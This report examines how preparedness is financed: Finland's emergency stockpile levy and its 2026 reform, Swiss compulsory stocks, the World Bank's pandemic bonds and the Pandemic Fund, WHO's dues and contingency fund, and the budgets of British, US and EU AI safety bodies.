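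Revenue from Finland's stockpile levy never enters the state budget. Parliament sets the rate by law, and the fund receives whatever the levy raises, without a yearly vote. The fund has also earned income from shares in companies such as Fingrid, which runs the national electricity grid.

Companies help to run the system as well as paying for it. Those in each industry meet in a "pool" to plan how they would keep working in a crisis. Membership is voluntary, and a business representative chairs each pool. *Finland's response to the Covid-19 epidemic*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, describes a "platform of trust" on which companies that normally compete can plan together. Until 2026 the private sector also held half the seats on the board that approved the agency's budget, according to the Finnish parliament's commerce committee (*Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 22/2025 vp*,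 2025).

### The masks of March 2020

On 23 March 2020 the health ministry opened the stockpile of protective equipment and medical supplies. According to the Library of Congress (2020), Finland had never used medical equipment or medicine from the stockpile before. The agency sent the equipment to the five university hospital districts in proportion to their population, which passed it on to other hospitals and care services in their areas.

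Some of the protective equipment was past its expiry date. The Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *The Finnish State will ensure the sufficiency of protective equipment* (2020) said that a state research centre, VTT, had tested the expired items that February and that they had been stored in good conditions. The announcement did not give their age. According to The Nomad Today, a representative of the health workers' union Tehy complained that some of the equipment smelled bad.

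The agency usually rotates its goods through ordinary trade before they lose quality, so the expired masks are surprising. Rotation evidently failed to keep all the protective equipment in date. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, because the details of the stockpile are classified; France similarly published only the total value of its stock. Even so, Finland had supplies to hand out in the first weeks, while Ontario had no usable N95s.

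The agency then had to buy more in a hurry. Finnish hospitals were using about 450,000 surgical masks a day that spring, and other health and social services about as many again, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Production of personal protective equipment launched in Finland as planned*. In April a shipment of two million surgical masks, about two days' supply at that rate, and 230,000 respirators arrived from China. The next day officials found that the masks did not meet the standard for hospitals, according to AFP's *Finland discovers masks bought from China not hospital safe*.

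The agency's choice of suppliers did more damage. It paid about €10 million for unusable equipment from companies it knew were troubled, The Nomad Today reported. One supplier owned a plastic surgery clinic and another had run a quick-loan business. The agency's head, Tomi Lounema, resigned after the prime minister said she had lost confidence in him, Kauranen reported for Reuters. The board commissioned a review from the accounting firm KPMG, and the agency suspended two other managers, according to The Nomad Today.

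The agency's protected fund let it spend immediately, but it lacked staff who knew the mask trade. Hospitals depended less on the agency than headlines suggested, because hospital districts, municipalities and private health companies made about 90% of the country's purchases of protective equipment, according to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Current situation of protective equipment of health and social services*.

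Observers disagree about how well Finland did. *Lessons from Coronavirus* (2020), from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the preparations were not enough. ANU National Security College's *Could Australia learn about preparedness from Finland* calls the expired equipment a temporary setback. Finland partly passes the readiness test, because it had usable stock and could distribute it, but some of the stock was old and replenishing it went badly.

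### How the fee lost half its value

The National Audit Office of Finland reported in *Funding base for security of supply* (December 2025) that the fee's yearly revenue had almost halved since the early 2000s, adjusted for inflation. The fee no longer covered even the cost of stockpiling. In 2025 it raised €36.4 million, while stockpiling cost €40.0 million, according to the stockpiling agency's own accounts.

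Most of the fund's €2.1 billion balance sheet consisted of fuel, grain and other goods in storage, and only a small part was money the agency could spend. The agency could sell stock to pay its bills, but that would shrink the stockpile the fund exists to provide.

The fee lost value for two reasons. Its rates are fixed amounts per litre or kilowatt-hour that do not rise with prices, and people have been buying less of the fuel that pays the higher rates. Revenue in constant prices is

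$\text{Real revenue} = \dfrac{\text{rate} \times \text{quantity sold}}{\text{price level}}$

Suppose a country charges 0.68 cents a litre on 5 billion litres of fuel, which raises €34 million. Over twenty years, prices rise by 2% a year, or 49% in total, and fuel sales fall by a fifth.

| After twenty years | Revenue in cash | Revenue in first-year prices |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation only | €34.0 million | €22.9 million |
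| Falling sales only | €27.2 million | €27.2 million |
| Both | €27.2 million | €18.3 million |

The levy loses 46% of its value, close to what happened in Finland, although nobody has voted to cut it.

The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi nestemäisten polttoaineiden valmisteverosta annetun lain liitteen* (2025), the bill that raised the fee, explains why the fee's base was shrinking. Engines and buildings now use less energy. Heating plants have switched to wood and other solid biomass, which is exempt from the fee, and heat pumps run on electricity, which carried a low fee. Blending more biofuel into petrol and diesel increased revenue, because biofuels carried a higher fee per unit of energy than fossil fuels. Nominal revenue peaked at nearly €48 million a year in the 2010s and fell to €38 million in 2024.

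Electric cars show how fast such a base can shrink. At the old rates, someone driving 15,000 kilometres a year in a petrol car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres would have paid the fund about €7.14 a year. Someone driving the same distance in an electric car that uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres would have paid 35 cents. Each driver who switched therefore cut their contribution by about 95%, while Finland still needed just as large a stockpile.

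The ministry considered linking the fee to inflation but rejected the idea, arguing that indexing would matter little compared with the forecast decline in the tax base, and that updating one column of the tax tables each year would confuse taxpayers. The ministry's own forecast makes the first argument doubtful. At the old rates, it expected revenue to fall by about 8%, from about €36 million in 2026 to €33 million in 2030. Inflation of 2% a year would reduce the real value of that revenue by almost as much again.

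Finland's levy has kept its value only a little better than some unprotected budgets. American grants for state and local preparedness, which Congress votes on every year, lost 59% of their real value between 2003 and 2024. With a levy, a fund's managers don't have to argue over its budget every year, but they also lose a yearly chance to ask for more. According to the ministry, nobody had reviewed the basis of the Finnish fee in recent decades.

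### Other agencies' bills

The auditors also found that the fund was paying for work that other parts of government were responsible for. It had covered salaries at the National Cyber Security Centre and the development projects, purchases and daily expenses of other authorities. In some cases those authorities had set aside no money of their own for critical functions, so the agency paid for them.

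This is supplanting, and the money's protected status may have encouraged it. A ministry under pressure to save can leave a necessary task unfunded if it expects a fund outside the budget to pay for it. The auditors also questioned whether the fund should automatically support Virve, the authorities' radio network. Cyber security and emergency radio are reasonable parts of preparedness, and the agency could argue that a crisis would affect several ministries at once. But each of these payments left less for stocks while the fee was losing value, and parliament could not easily see this happening because the state budget did not show what ministries spent on security of supply.

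Having business members on the board did not prevent this. According to the auditors, the chief executive had decided on nearly all the agency's guidelines since 2020, and the board had not carried out its legal duties to organise risk management. The auditors recommended that the economy ministry specify what the fund may pay for.

### The reform of April 2026

Finland replaced the 1992 act and changed the fee on 1 April 2026. According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026), the agency became an ordinary government agency, and its running costs of about €25 million a year moved to the state budget. The fund stayed outside the budget to pay for stocks and other practical measures.

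The government raised the fee on electricity from 0.013 to 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also recalculated the fuel rates according to energy content, partly to comply with European tax rules, but kept their total yield about the same. The table uses the ministry's figures, in millions of euros. The 2026 column assumes a full year at the new rates.

| Source of the fee | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
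| Petrol | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Diesel | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| Light fuel oil | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Electricity | 10.0 | 66.3 |
| Other fuels | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 38.4 | 92.1 |

Electricity now provides 72% of the revenue, up from 26%. The owner of the electric car in the earlier example would pay about €2.30 a year instead of 35 cents, so the fund loses much less when drivers switch from petrol to electric cars.

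Official documents give several revenue figures for the new fee, and two of them are the same number with different meanings.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| €36 million | A full year at the old rates |
| €92 million | A full year at the new rates |
| €66 million, in the agency's accounts of its funding | Expected total revenue in 2026, when the new rates began in April |
| €66 million, in the debate over the bill | Electricity's part of a full year at the new rates |

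In *Funding*, the National Emergency Supply Agency expects about €92 million in 2027. The other €66 million appears in a dissent by the Greens, the Left Alliance and the Social Democrats, attached to the finance committee's report on the bill (Valtiovarainvaliokunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö VaVM 2/2026 vp*, 2026).

Three months at the old rates and nine at the new ones should bring in about €78 million in 2026, which is €12 million more than the agency expects. The agency does not explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that tax reaches the fund some time after people use the energy. A two-month delay would reduce the total to about €69 million. Finns also use a lot of electricity between January and March, when the old rate still applied, which would lower the total a little further.

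### Objections to the new fee

The increase caused a political dispute over a levy that hardly anyone had noticed. Of the 21 business submissions on the draft bill, 17 opposed the higher levy on electricity. Energiateollisuus (2026), the energy industry's association, complained that the government was putting the whole increase on clean electricity, which the association considers a national competitive advantage. Factories in the lower tax class now pay more in levy than in electricity tax, and their total tax on electricity has more than doubled. Critics also pointed out that only energy users pay for the stockpile, although all kinds of industries benefit from it.

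The increase is small for households. An electrically heated house that uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays about €18 more, and *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*, by the grid company Caruna, puts the increase at a few euros for a home that uses 5,000. Industry pays nearly half of the increase, however, and large companies employ people to monitor such charges.

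The finance ministry opposed the principle of the levy, arguing in the explanatory text of its own bill that ordinary budget money would serve the purpose better. Revenue from the fee depends on the weather, the economy and how people heat their homes, which have little to do with how many masks or how much grain the country needs. Earmarking also takes the money out of parliament's yearly decisions. The government intends to top up the fund from the budget if the fee falls short, and the ministry reasoned that this would make the earmark pointless.

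The ministry is right that the revenue is unrelated to need. But its alternative assumes that parliament would vote enough money every year, and when that doesn't happen, funding can fall quickly, as it did for France's stockpile. The French state and health insurers cut their combined subsidy by 56% in four years, while Finland's fee took about two decades to lose almost half its value. A slower decline at least gives auditors time to notice and a government time to respond, as Finland's eventually did.

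The reform may not last, because its target of €91.9 million is based on 2023 costs and the new rates are still not linked to inflation. If prices rise by 2% a year and consumption stays level, €92 million in 2036 will buy what about €75 million bought in 2026. Growing use of electricity could make up the difference, but forecasts vary widely, with Fingrid's scenarios for Finland's electricity consumption in 2035 ranging from 104 to 159 terawatt-hours. The commerce committee noted that the reform took no account of inflation and that nobody had studied which other sources could share the burden.

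Moving the running costs to the yearly budget saves the fund €25 million a year but exposes the agency's staff to ordinary budget cuts, while the money for the stocks remains protected. The law also abolished the old board, which makes outside scrutiny more important. A steering group of officials from all the ministries, joined by two business experts under the committee's amendments, now advises the economy ministry but cannot make decisions.

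### How Swiss importers hold the stocks

Private companies hold Switzerland's compulsory stocks. The National Economic Supply Act lets the government list essential goods, including fuels, staple foods, fertiliser and certain medicines, and require the companies that import them or first sell them in Switzerland to keep a reserve. Each company signs a contract with the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. The company owns the goods and can rotate them through its business, but it may not let the quantity fall below the agreed level without permission. For most goods, the reserves cover roughly three to four and a half months of normal demand.

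Holding several months of extra stock costs money, so a company that did it alone would lose customers to competitors that did not. Guarantee funds prevent this by spreading the cost over the whole trade. Industry bodies run the funds under federal supervision, with separate funds for products such as oil, food and medicines.

1. Importers sell 12,000 tonnes of sugar a year, and the government requires a reserve of four months, or 4,000 tonnes.
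2. Storage, capital and losses from falling prices cost 60 francs a year for each tonne in reserve, or 240,000 francs in total.
3. The guarantee fund charges 20 francs on every tonne that importers bring in, which raises 240,000 francs.
4. The fund pays this money to the companies in proportion to the reserves they hold.
5. The companies add the charge to their prices, so people who buy sugar pay for the sugar reserve.

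The federal government also guarantees the bank loans that companies use to buy the reserves, which lowers their interest costs. The treasury pays little in ordinary years, so abolishing the system would save almost nothing.

This design also works better than Finland's when sales of the charged product fall. If sugar sales fall by a quarter, to 9,000 tonnes, the four-month reserve falls to 3,000 tonnes and its cost to 180,000 francs, so the same charge of 20 francs a tonne still covers it. If storage becomes more expensive, the fund can raise the charge without waiting for a new tax law. In Finland, petrol buyers helped to pay for masks and grain, and the need for those did not fall when people bought less petrol.

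The Swiss method works only for goods with a steady commercial market. A company can rotate heating oil or a common antibiotic through its normal sales, but not a smallpox drug that nobody buys outside an emergency. The American government had to create Project BioShield for such drugs. A charge on goods also could not easily pay for laboratories or epidemiologists.

### Ethanol and masks in Switzerland

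Switzerland's best-known failure in 2020 was a shortage of ethanol, the main ingredient of many hand disinfectants. For generations the federal government had a monopoly on importing ethanol, mainly to control and tax alcohol, and the federal alcohol administration kept a reserve. The government sold the trading business and opened the market at the start of 2019. The reserve ended with the monopoly, and no importer had a legal duty to replace it. The shortage came a little over a year later, when demand for disinfectant soared.

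Liberalising the ethanol market was reasonable, and it could have been harmless if officials had added ethanol to the list of compulsory stocks at the same time. But the reserve had depended on an institution with another purpose, and it was easy to overlook when that institution closed. The government later moved to rebuild a reserve.

Masks were at most a small part of the compulsory system. The federal pandemic plan left hospitals and cantons to keep their own, as officials in France and Ontario had done. Many Swiss hospitals and cantons had too few when the virus arrived, so the army's pharmacy had to buy large quantities for the country on the world market. Taiwan's law, by comparison, required hospitals to hold protective equipment.

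Switzerland has since started to reform the supply office. A part-time delegate from business traditionally headed the office, but the government decided to make the post full-time. It has also planned wider compulsory stocks of medicines after repeated shortages unrelated to the pandemic.

### Why both systems lasted

In both countries many buyers each pay a very small amount, and the payments continue unless someone changes the rules. This probably explains much of why the arrangements have lasted. Finland's worked best while the fee was too small to attract attention, which is also why the fee's value could fall for so long without a public argument. The protests of 2025 suggest that concentrating the cost on one group gives that group a reason to fight it.

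Industry involvement gives both systems supporters who are not seeking grants. Swiss companies receive payments for the stocks they hold, and Finnish companies get plans and contacts that help them in ordinary disruptions. In the Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*, Heli Tammivuori of the Finnish agency said that voluntary work must offer companies enough added value for them to keep putting resources into it. Business groups warned the commerce committee that the 2026 law would give officials a larger role and reduce companies' say in planning. The committee supported the law but wanted parliament to monitor whether this happened.

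The stocks are also useful between major emergencies. Switzerland released some of its compulsory fuel stocks in 2018, when low water on the Rhine held up fuel barges, and it has repeatedly used its medicine reserves to cover shortages. Voters and ministers can therefore see the stocks produce results even in years without a war or a pandemic.

The military rationale can help a stockpile survive several decades without an outbreak, but it is the hardest part for other countries to copy. Finland has a long border with Russia, and landlocked Switzerland was surrounded by fighting armies in two world wars, so people in both countries could easily imagine a blockade. Finland's defence committee also took part in the 2025 review, and the commerce committee stressed that the armed forces use the same fuel networks, transport and medical supplies as everyone else.

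A stockpiling system maintained because of the threat of war may neglect supplies needed only in a pandemic. Finland and Switzerland both kept large reserves of fuel and grain, but Finland let some of its protective equipment expire, and Switzerland gave up its ethanol reserve and left most mask stockpiling to others.

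## International funds: WHO and the World Bank

No authority can tax governments the way Finland can tax everyone who buys electricity or Switzerland can make every importer help pay for reserves. International preparedness money therefore comes from membership dues, which countries keep low by agreement, and from donations, which they can stop.

Much of the benefit of preparedness crosses borders, so Fan and colleagues call the containment of pandemics a global public good. Suppose a laboratory network costs a poor country $10 million a year. By catching outbreaks early, it saves that country an average of $4 million a year and 20 other countries $1 million each. The network saves $24 million a year in total, but the country would lose $6 million a year by paying for it alone. The other 20 could cover that loss with $300,000 each and still gain $700,000 each, but each would gain more if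 the other 19 paid.

Since the West African Ebola epidemic, governments have tried to solve the problem of boom-and-bust funding with insurance, a fund financed by voluntary pledges, and higher dues for the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency.

### Insurance against outbreaks

Donors were slow to send money to West Africa in 2014, so the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016. It had a cash reserve and, from July 2017, up to $425 million of insurance for the world's poorest countries. Australia, Germany, Japan and the Bank's own fund for poor countries paid for the facility.

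Most of the insurance took the form of catastrophe bonds, which work like this:

1. An investor buys $1 million of bonds, and the World Bank holds the money.
2. The investor receives interest plus a premium, which the donors pay.
3. If no outbreak meets the bond's conditions within three years, the investor gets the $1 million back.
4. If an outbreak does meet them, some or all of the $1 million goes to the facility, and the investor loses it.

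The rest came from swaps, in which an insurer collects a premium and pays out only if an outbreak meets the conditions. The amounts and diseases below come from the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), the investors' returns from Gulf Times, and the split of the payout from the trade publication Artemis. Libor was a benchmark interest rate.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Pandemic flu, coronaviruses | Ebola and Marburg, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
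| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Yearly return on the bonds | Libor plus 6.5% | Libor plus 11.1% |
| Most it could pay for a coronavirus | $45.84 million | $150 million |

The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that killed more than 2,200 people in eastern Congo between 2018 and 2020. Its conditions required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a handful of people died across the border in Uganda. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) quotes a 2017 speech in which Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, said that at the first case of Ebola "a bunch of cash" would go out to stop it.

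The facility did pay out some money from a cash reserve that donors had set aside. The reserve provided $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019. It could pay within days of a decision by the facility's steering body, whereas the insurance could pay only after an outbreak had passed a series of statistical tests.

### Four months to a payout

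For a coronavirus, the insurance paid only when the outbreak met all of these conditions:

- It had caused at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries that the World Bank serves.
- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Cases were still growing exponentially in the countries that the Bank serves.

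China alone had reported more than 250 deaths from COVID-19 by early February 2020, but the 12-week rule blocked any payment until late March. The outbreak first passed the growth test in the week beginning 31 March. The independent firm that did the calculations also needed data from the following week, so it did not report until mid-April. On 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money reached them by the end of September.

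The World Bank points out that when the outbreak met the insurance's payout conditions, the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62% of the world total, so for them the money arrived fairly early. This defence is reasonable, but poor countries were testing few people and must have missed many cases. The Bank's ordinary lending was also faster and much larger than the insurance payout. According to *Consider inequality*, the Bank approved a $1.9 billion fast-track package for developing countries while the insurance was still blocked.

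### Who gained from the bonds?

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums over three years and the insurance paid out $195.84 million, so the investors lost money overall. In 2019, though, they were collecting high interest while people died of Ebola, as critics often complained.

Ignoring Libor, holders of the Class A bonds earned about $44 million over three years and lost $37.5 million. Holders of the riskier Class B bonds earned about $32 million and lost all $95 million of their capital.

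However, the bonds matured on 15 July 2020, so if the pandemic had begun a year later, the donors would have paid the same premiums and received nothing. *Consider inequality* notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions for payment.

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". He thought governments had wanted an initiative to announce and Bank officials had liked the sound of private sector involvement, according to *The devil's in the detail* (2025). GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes Olga Jonas, who had coordinated the Bank's work on bird flu, as arguing that the Bank could attract investors only by making a payout less likely.

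Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's adviser on pandemic financing, replied in Financial Advisor's *Investors cash in on Ebola bonds that haven't paid out* that the bonds filled a gap between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid. GlobalCapital conceded that this bond was badly designed but defended the general method of selling disaster risk to investors.

Both sides have a point, because insurance suits some outbreaks much better than others. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, $150 million of cover costs at least $4.5 million a year, plus the investors' profit. That may be a good way to insure against a severe pandemic. But small outbreaks that might become epidemics happen far more often. If the same policy paid out every third year, it would cost at least $50 million a year, and donors could save the investors' profit by keeping the cash themselves. Insurance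 is therefore a poor way to fund early containment, which Kim had promised.

The facility also did nothing for preparedness, because its rules barred countries from using the money before an outbreak. Even a country bordering an epidemic could not claim until the disease had spread there. Jonas (2019), in *Pandemic bonds*, preferred spending on ordinary veterinary and public health services, with annual returns estimated at 25% to 88% in World Bank analyses.

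The Bank did not renew the insurance and closed the facility in April 2021. Efforts to arrange money before an outbreak have continued, and in September 2026 Britain backed a World Bank framework for "Day Zero" financing, according to Newsroom America (2026).

### The Pandemic Fund

The World Bank's next attempt, the Pandemic Fund, gives grants for preparedness itself. It pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries, mostly through agencies such as WHO and the development banks. The Fund opened in September 2022 with $1.4 billion in pledges, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. The total later rose to $2 billion.

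In July 2024 the Pandemic Fund began a campaign for another $2 billion. Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* reported that the Fund had $982 million by the main pledging event in Brazil that autumn. In June 2026 the Fund still put its total since 2022 at "nearly" $3 billion, from 28 governments and foundations (Pandemic Fund, 2026). It had therefore raised only about half the campaign's target after nearly two years.

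Pledges are also worth less than money in the bank. The World Bank's *Pandemic Fund Trust Fund Financial Report* tracks what happened to them, in millions of dollars:

| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received from donors | 1,284 | 1,732 |
| Investment income so far | 91 | 169 |
| Sent to agencies for projects | 86 | 225 |
| Still held by the World Bank | 1,264 | 1,615 |

Donors had pledged $2,672 million by June 2025, and the Fund had received 65% of it. Another $523 million was due under signed agreements. The United States had pledged the remaining $417 million without a signed agreement. Its pledges totaled $1,117 million, more than two-fifths of the total, of which it had paid $700 million. Congress voted $615.6 million for global health security for fiscal 2026, but the Fund must share this money with other recipients, including an international vaccine coalition (Devex,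 *US budget matters*).

The Fund has been slow to spend its money. By June 2025 it had earned three-quarters as much from investments as it had paid out for projects. About $640 million of its cash was committed to grants and running costs, but another $975 million was uncommitted. Holding some money back makes sense when next year's donations are uncertain, and a donor's parliament cannot easily take back money it has already paid to the World Bank. But money held back does not pay for work such as training epidemiologists, and applicants were asking for more than six times what the Fund offered.

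| Round | Grants awarded | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | July 2023 | $338 million |
| Second | September and October 2024 | $547 million, including $129 million that the Fund fast-tracked for mpox |
| Third | February 2026 | $500 million |
| Fourth | Opened in April 2026 | Up to $244 million |

The third and fourth rounds together would use about three-quarters of the uncommitted $975 million. The fourth is open only to high-risk countries that have never had a grant of their own.

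The Fund reports that its first $1.4 billion of grants "unlocked" another $10.1 billion, of which $4.0 billion came from the countries' own budgets and $6.1 billion from international partners. The $10.1 billion is all the other money that went into the same projects. Governments and development banks might have spent some of it without the grants, but the figures don't show how much.

Evidence on results is still limited. In the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026), projects from the first two funding rounds report training over 140,000 health workers. They also tracked 31 outbreaks against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and start investigating, and seven days to mount an effective response. About half met the target. The Fund compares this with 14% in its previous report, but that report covered too few outbreaks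 for a meaningful comparison.

### Ebola in 2026

A new Ebola epidemic tested the Fund before most of its projects were finished. On 17 May 2026, WHO declared an international emergency over an outbreak in Central and East Africa. The Bundibugyo virus, which has no vaccine or treatment and is related to the better-known Ebola virus, caused the outbreak.

Within two weeks the Pandemic Fund's board had approved up to $220.6 million. According to the board's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026), up to $175.7 million of this would come from existing projects in nine countries, including Congo, Kenya and Ethiopia. The other $44.9 million would come from faster approval of grants that Uganda and two other countries were already preparing.

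The Fund acted much faster than the old insurance, but four-fifths of the package was money it had already given for preparedness, much as the White House had used Ebola money against Zika in 2016. The Fund's mandate includes response, and a laboratory equipped for this epidemic can also test for the next disease. But money spent on burial teams or fuel is no longer available for preparedness, and the board did not promise to replace it.

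Donors committed new money once the danger was visible. Around a meeting in New York on 23 September, their commitments to the Ebola response reached about $2.9 billion in cash and goods, including $886 million from the United States, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). The Pandemic Fund had raised roughly the same amount in four years to prepare for every kind of outbreak. The two sums overlap slightly because the Pandemic Fund contributed to the Ebola response.

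Leaders at the UN General Assembly that same week stressed the need for sustained investment in preparedness, according to WHO's *World leaders renew commitment to protect the world from future pandemics* (2026). Poorer countries may have to borrow much of the money. In *Development Banks To Become 'Major Funding Source' As Aid Recedes*, Sassmannshausen (2026) reports that experts expect development banks to replace shrinking aid as the main outside source of health money. Governments have seldom wanted World Bank loans for preparedness. A country that borrows for a laboratory must repay the whole loan, even though its neighbours also benefit.

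### WHO's dues and gifts

WHO is the only one of these institutions that can charge its members dues, which are based on each country's wealth and population. For decades, members kept the dues so low that voluntary contributions made up nearly 80% of WHO's budget, and donors earmarked most of that money for purposes they chose, according to the Center for Global Development's *Financing for Global Health Security and Pandemic Preparedness*. Few donors choose to pay for keeping staff ready between outbreaks.

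In 2022 WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in stages to half of the agency's core budget by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20% rise for 2024–25 and, in May 2025, another 20% rise for 2026–27.

By then President Trump had ordered the United States to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The country had provided 18% of WHO's funding, according to AllMind AI's *Donors pledge over $170 million to WHO ahead of US exit*, and it left owing two years of dues. Congress's 2025 rescission law also ended all American gifts to the organisation, according to Foreign Policy for America's *Global Health*.

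The rise in dues was large and took years to negotiate, but it could not fill that gap. The United States had owed 22% of all dues. If the other members, who owed 78%, each pay a fifth more, the total would be 93.6% of its previous level. That is too little to replace the American dues, and it leaves nothing to replace the American gifts.

Other donors offered WHO a little over $140 million a year in total. China pledged $500 million over five years, according to Medical Brief's *China pledges $500m to WHO, bridging US gap* (2025), and BusinessWorld reported more than $170 million from Switzerland, Sweden, Angola and others for 2025 to 2028. WHO still cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, and told members in November 2025 that it would lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026. The Bundibugyo epidemic began while those cuts were under way, and they left WHO with fewer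 people to respond. Blaming the cuts for the epidemic would be unfair without evidence that WHO responded late.

### The Contingency Fund for Emergencies

WHO set up a reserve, the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, in 2015 so that it could start work on an outbreak before donors answered an appeal. The reserve depends entirely on gifts. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from WHO.

| Year | All gifts | From Germany |
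|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| 2016 | 18.3 | 3.7 |
| 2017 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | 37.3 | 15.2 |
| 2019 | 53.9 | 17.1 |
| 2020 | 22.8 | 4.5 |
| 2021 | 46.3 | 31.6 |
| 2022 | 80.0 | 21.0 |
| 2023 | 34.5 | 23.3 |
| 2024 | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| 2025 | 10.6 | 0.1 |

Donations rose during the Congolese Ebola outbreak but dropped sharply in 2020, probably because donors were giving directly to the COVID-19 response. They rose again later in the pandemic, then fell by 87% in three years.

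A few decisions explain most of these swings. The 2022 peak came from a $50 million gift from the United States, its only contribution to the fund. Germany provided 39% of the total over the eleven years, and its decision to give almost nothing in 2025 caused nearly all of the fall from 2024. Altogether the fund has received $353 million, less than the balance of CDC's domestic reserve fund in March 2026.

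### How much is needed?

Four estimates of what the world should spend on preparedness range from under $2 billion to $40 billion a year, largely because they measure different things. The Center for Global Development compares three of them, and the fourth, from 2022, was the basis for the Pandemic Fund.

| Estimate | Billions of dollars a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank, 2012 | 1.9 to 3.4 | Bringing human and animal health services in 139 poorer countries up to international standards |
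| US National Academy of Medicine commission, 2016 | 4.5 | Better national health systems, a stronger WHO, and research on vaccines and drugs |
| McKinsey, a consulting firm, 2021 | 20 to 40, after 70 to 120 in total over the first two years | A much wider range of preparedness, including in rich countries |
| World Bank and WHO, 2022 | 10.5 | Extra international money only |

The estimates are not independent. The 2016 commission took the top of the World Bank's 2012 range, $3.4 billion, as its figure for national systems, then added about $1 billion for research and a small sum for WHO. McKinsey did not publish its full method. The World Bank and WHO estimated that poorer countries and global bodies needed about $31 billion a year in total, then subtracted roughly $20 billion that they thought governments and existing aid could provide, which left $10.5 billion. That figure is only as reliable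 as the $20 billion guess, and aid has since shrunk.

Even the lower estimates are far above what the Pandemic Fund provides. Its three completed rounds have averaged about $330 million a year since it opened, or 3% of the $10.5 billion. Counting all $10.1 billion of co-financing would raise the share to about a quarter, but much of that money may be money that would have been spent anyway.

The share of health aid going to preparedness and response rose to 16% in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic, and fell to 7% in 2017. Tom Bollyky and colleagues separately estimated that preparedness alone received 0.9% of health aid in 2019, the year before the COVID-19 pandemic.

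### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It commits countries to maintain or increase their own preparedness funding as necessary, within their means, and to help raise money for poorer countries. It also provides for a mechanism to coordinate existing sources of finance. However, it does not set an amount that countries must pay or a penalty for those that don't contribute.

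Its most promising source of money is an unfinished annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Companies that use the system would make yearly payments. A 2011 influenza framework set the precedent, and manufacturers that use WHO's laboratory network have paid WHO about $28 million a year under it. The influenza framework is the nearest thing to an international preparedness levy. It works because the companies need something the network can provide, whereas a government benefits from others' spending on preparedness even if it pays nothing itself.

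International Health Policies' *IHP news 906* (2026) notes that the agreement cannot take effect until countries finish the annex. They missed their original deadline of May 2026. In November they reaffirmed their commitment to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries will then have to ratify the agreement.

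## Paying for AI risk institutions

Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies to study the risks of advanced AI. Their staff test new models, for example for whether one could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Like epidemiologists, these testers have to be in place before an emergency, and they have little to show voters when nothing goes wrong. The three main bodies, in Britain, the United States and the European Union, depend on budgets that politicians can change every year.

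### Budgets since 2023

The British financial year starts in April, and the American fiscal year in the previous October.

| Year | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the start-up years | No money of its own | Did not exist |
| 2024 | Included in the start-up money | Up to $10 million | About €46.5 million to start up |
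| 2025 | £66 million | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | No separate figure |
| 2026 | £60 million planned | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | No separate figure |
| 2027 | £60 million planned | $27 million requested | No separate figure |

The British institute began in 2023 as a taskforce. That November, the government said it would maintain the 2024/25 level of funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and no act of Parliament establishes it, so ministers could close or merge it without new legislation.

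DSIT (2025) plans to give the institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, which it describes as enough "to maintain current operations". That is 9% less than the 2025/26 budget of £66 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget will buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget. Over the same period, DSIT's total research budget will grow faster than inflation, and the budget of ARIA, its agency for speculative research, will more than double.

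A four-year plan gives much less protection than the advance appropriation it resembles, because Parliament still votes DSIT's money every year. The department also says that its figures are a guide and that it may move funds between years and away from disappointing work.

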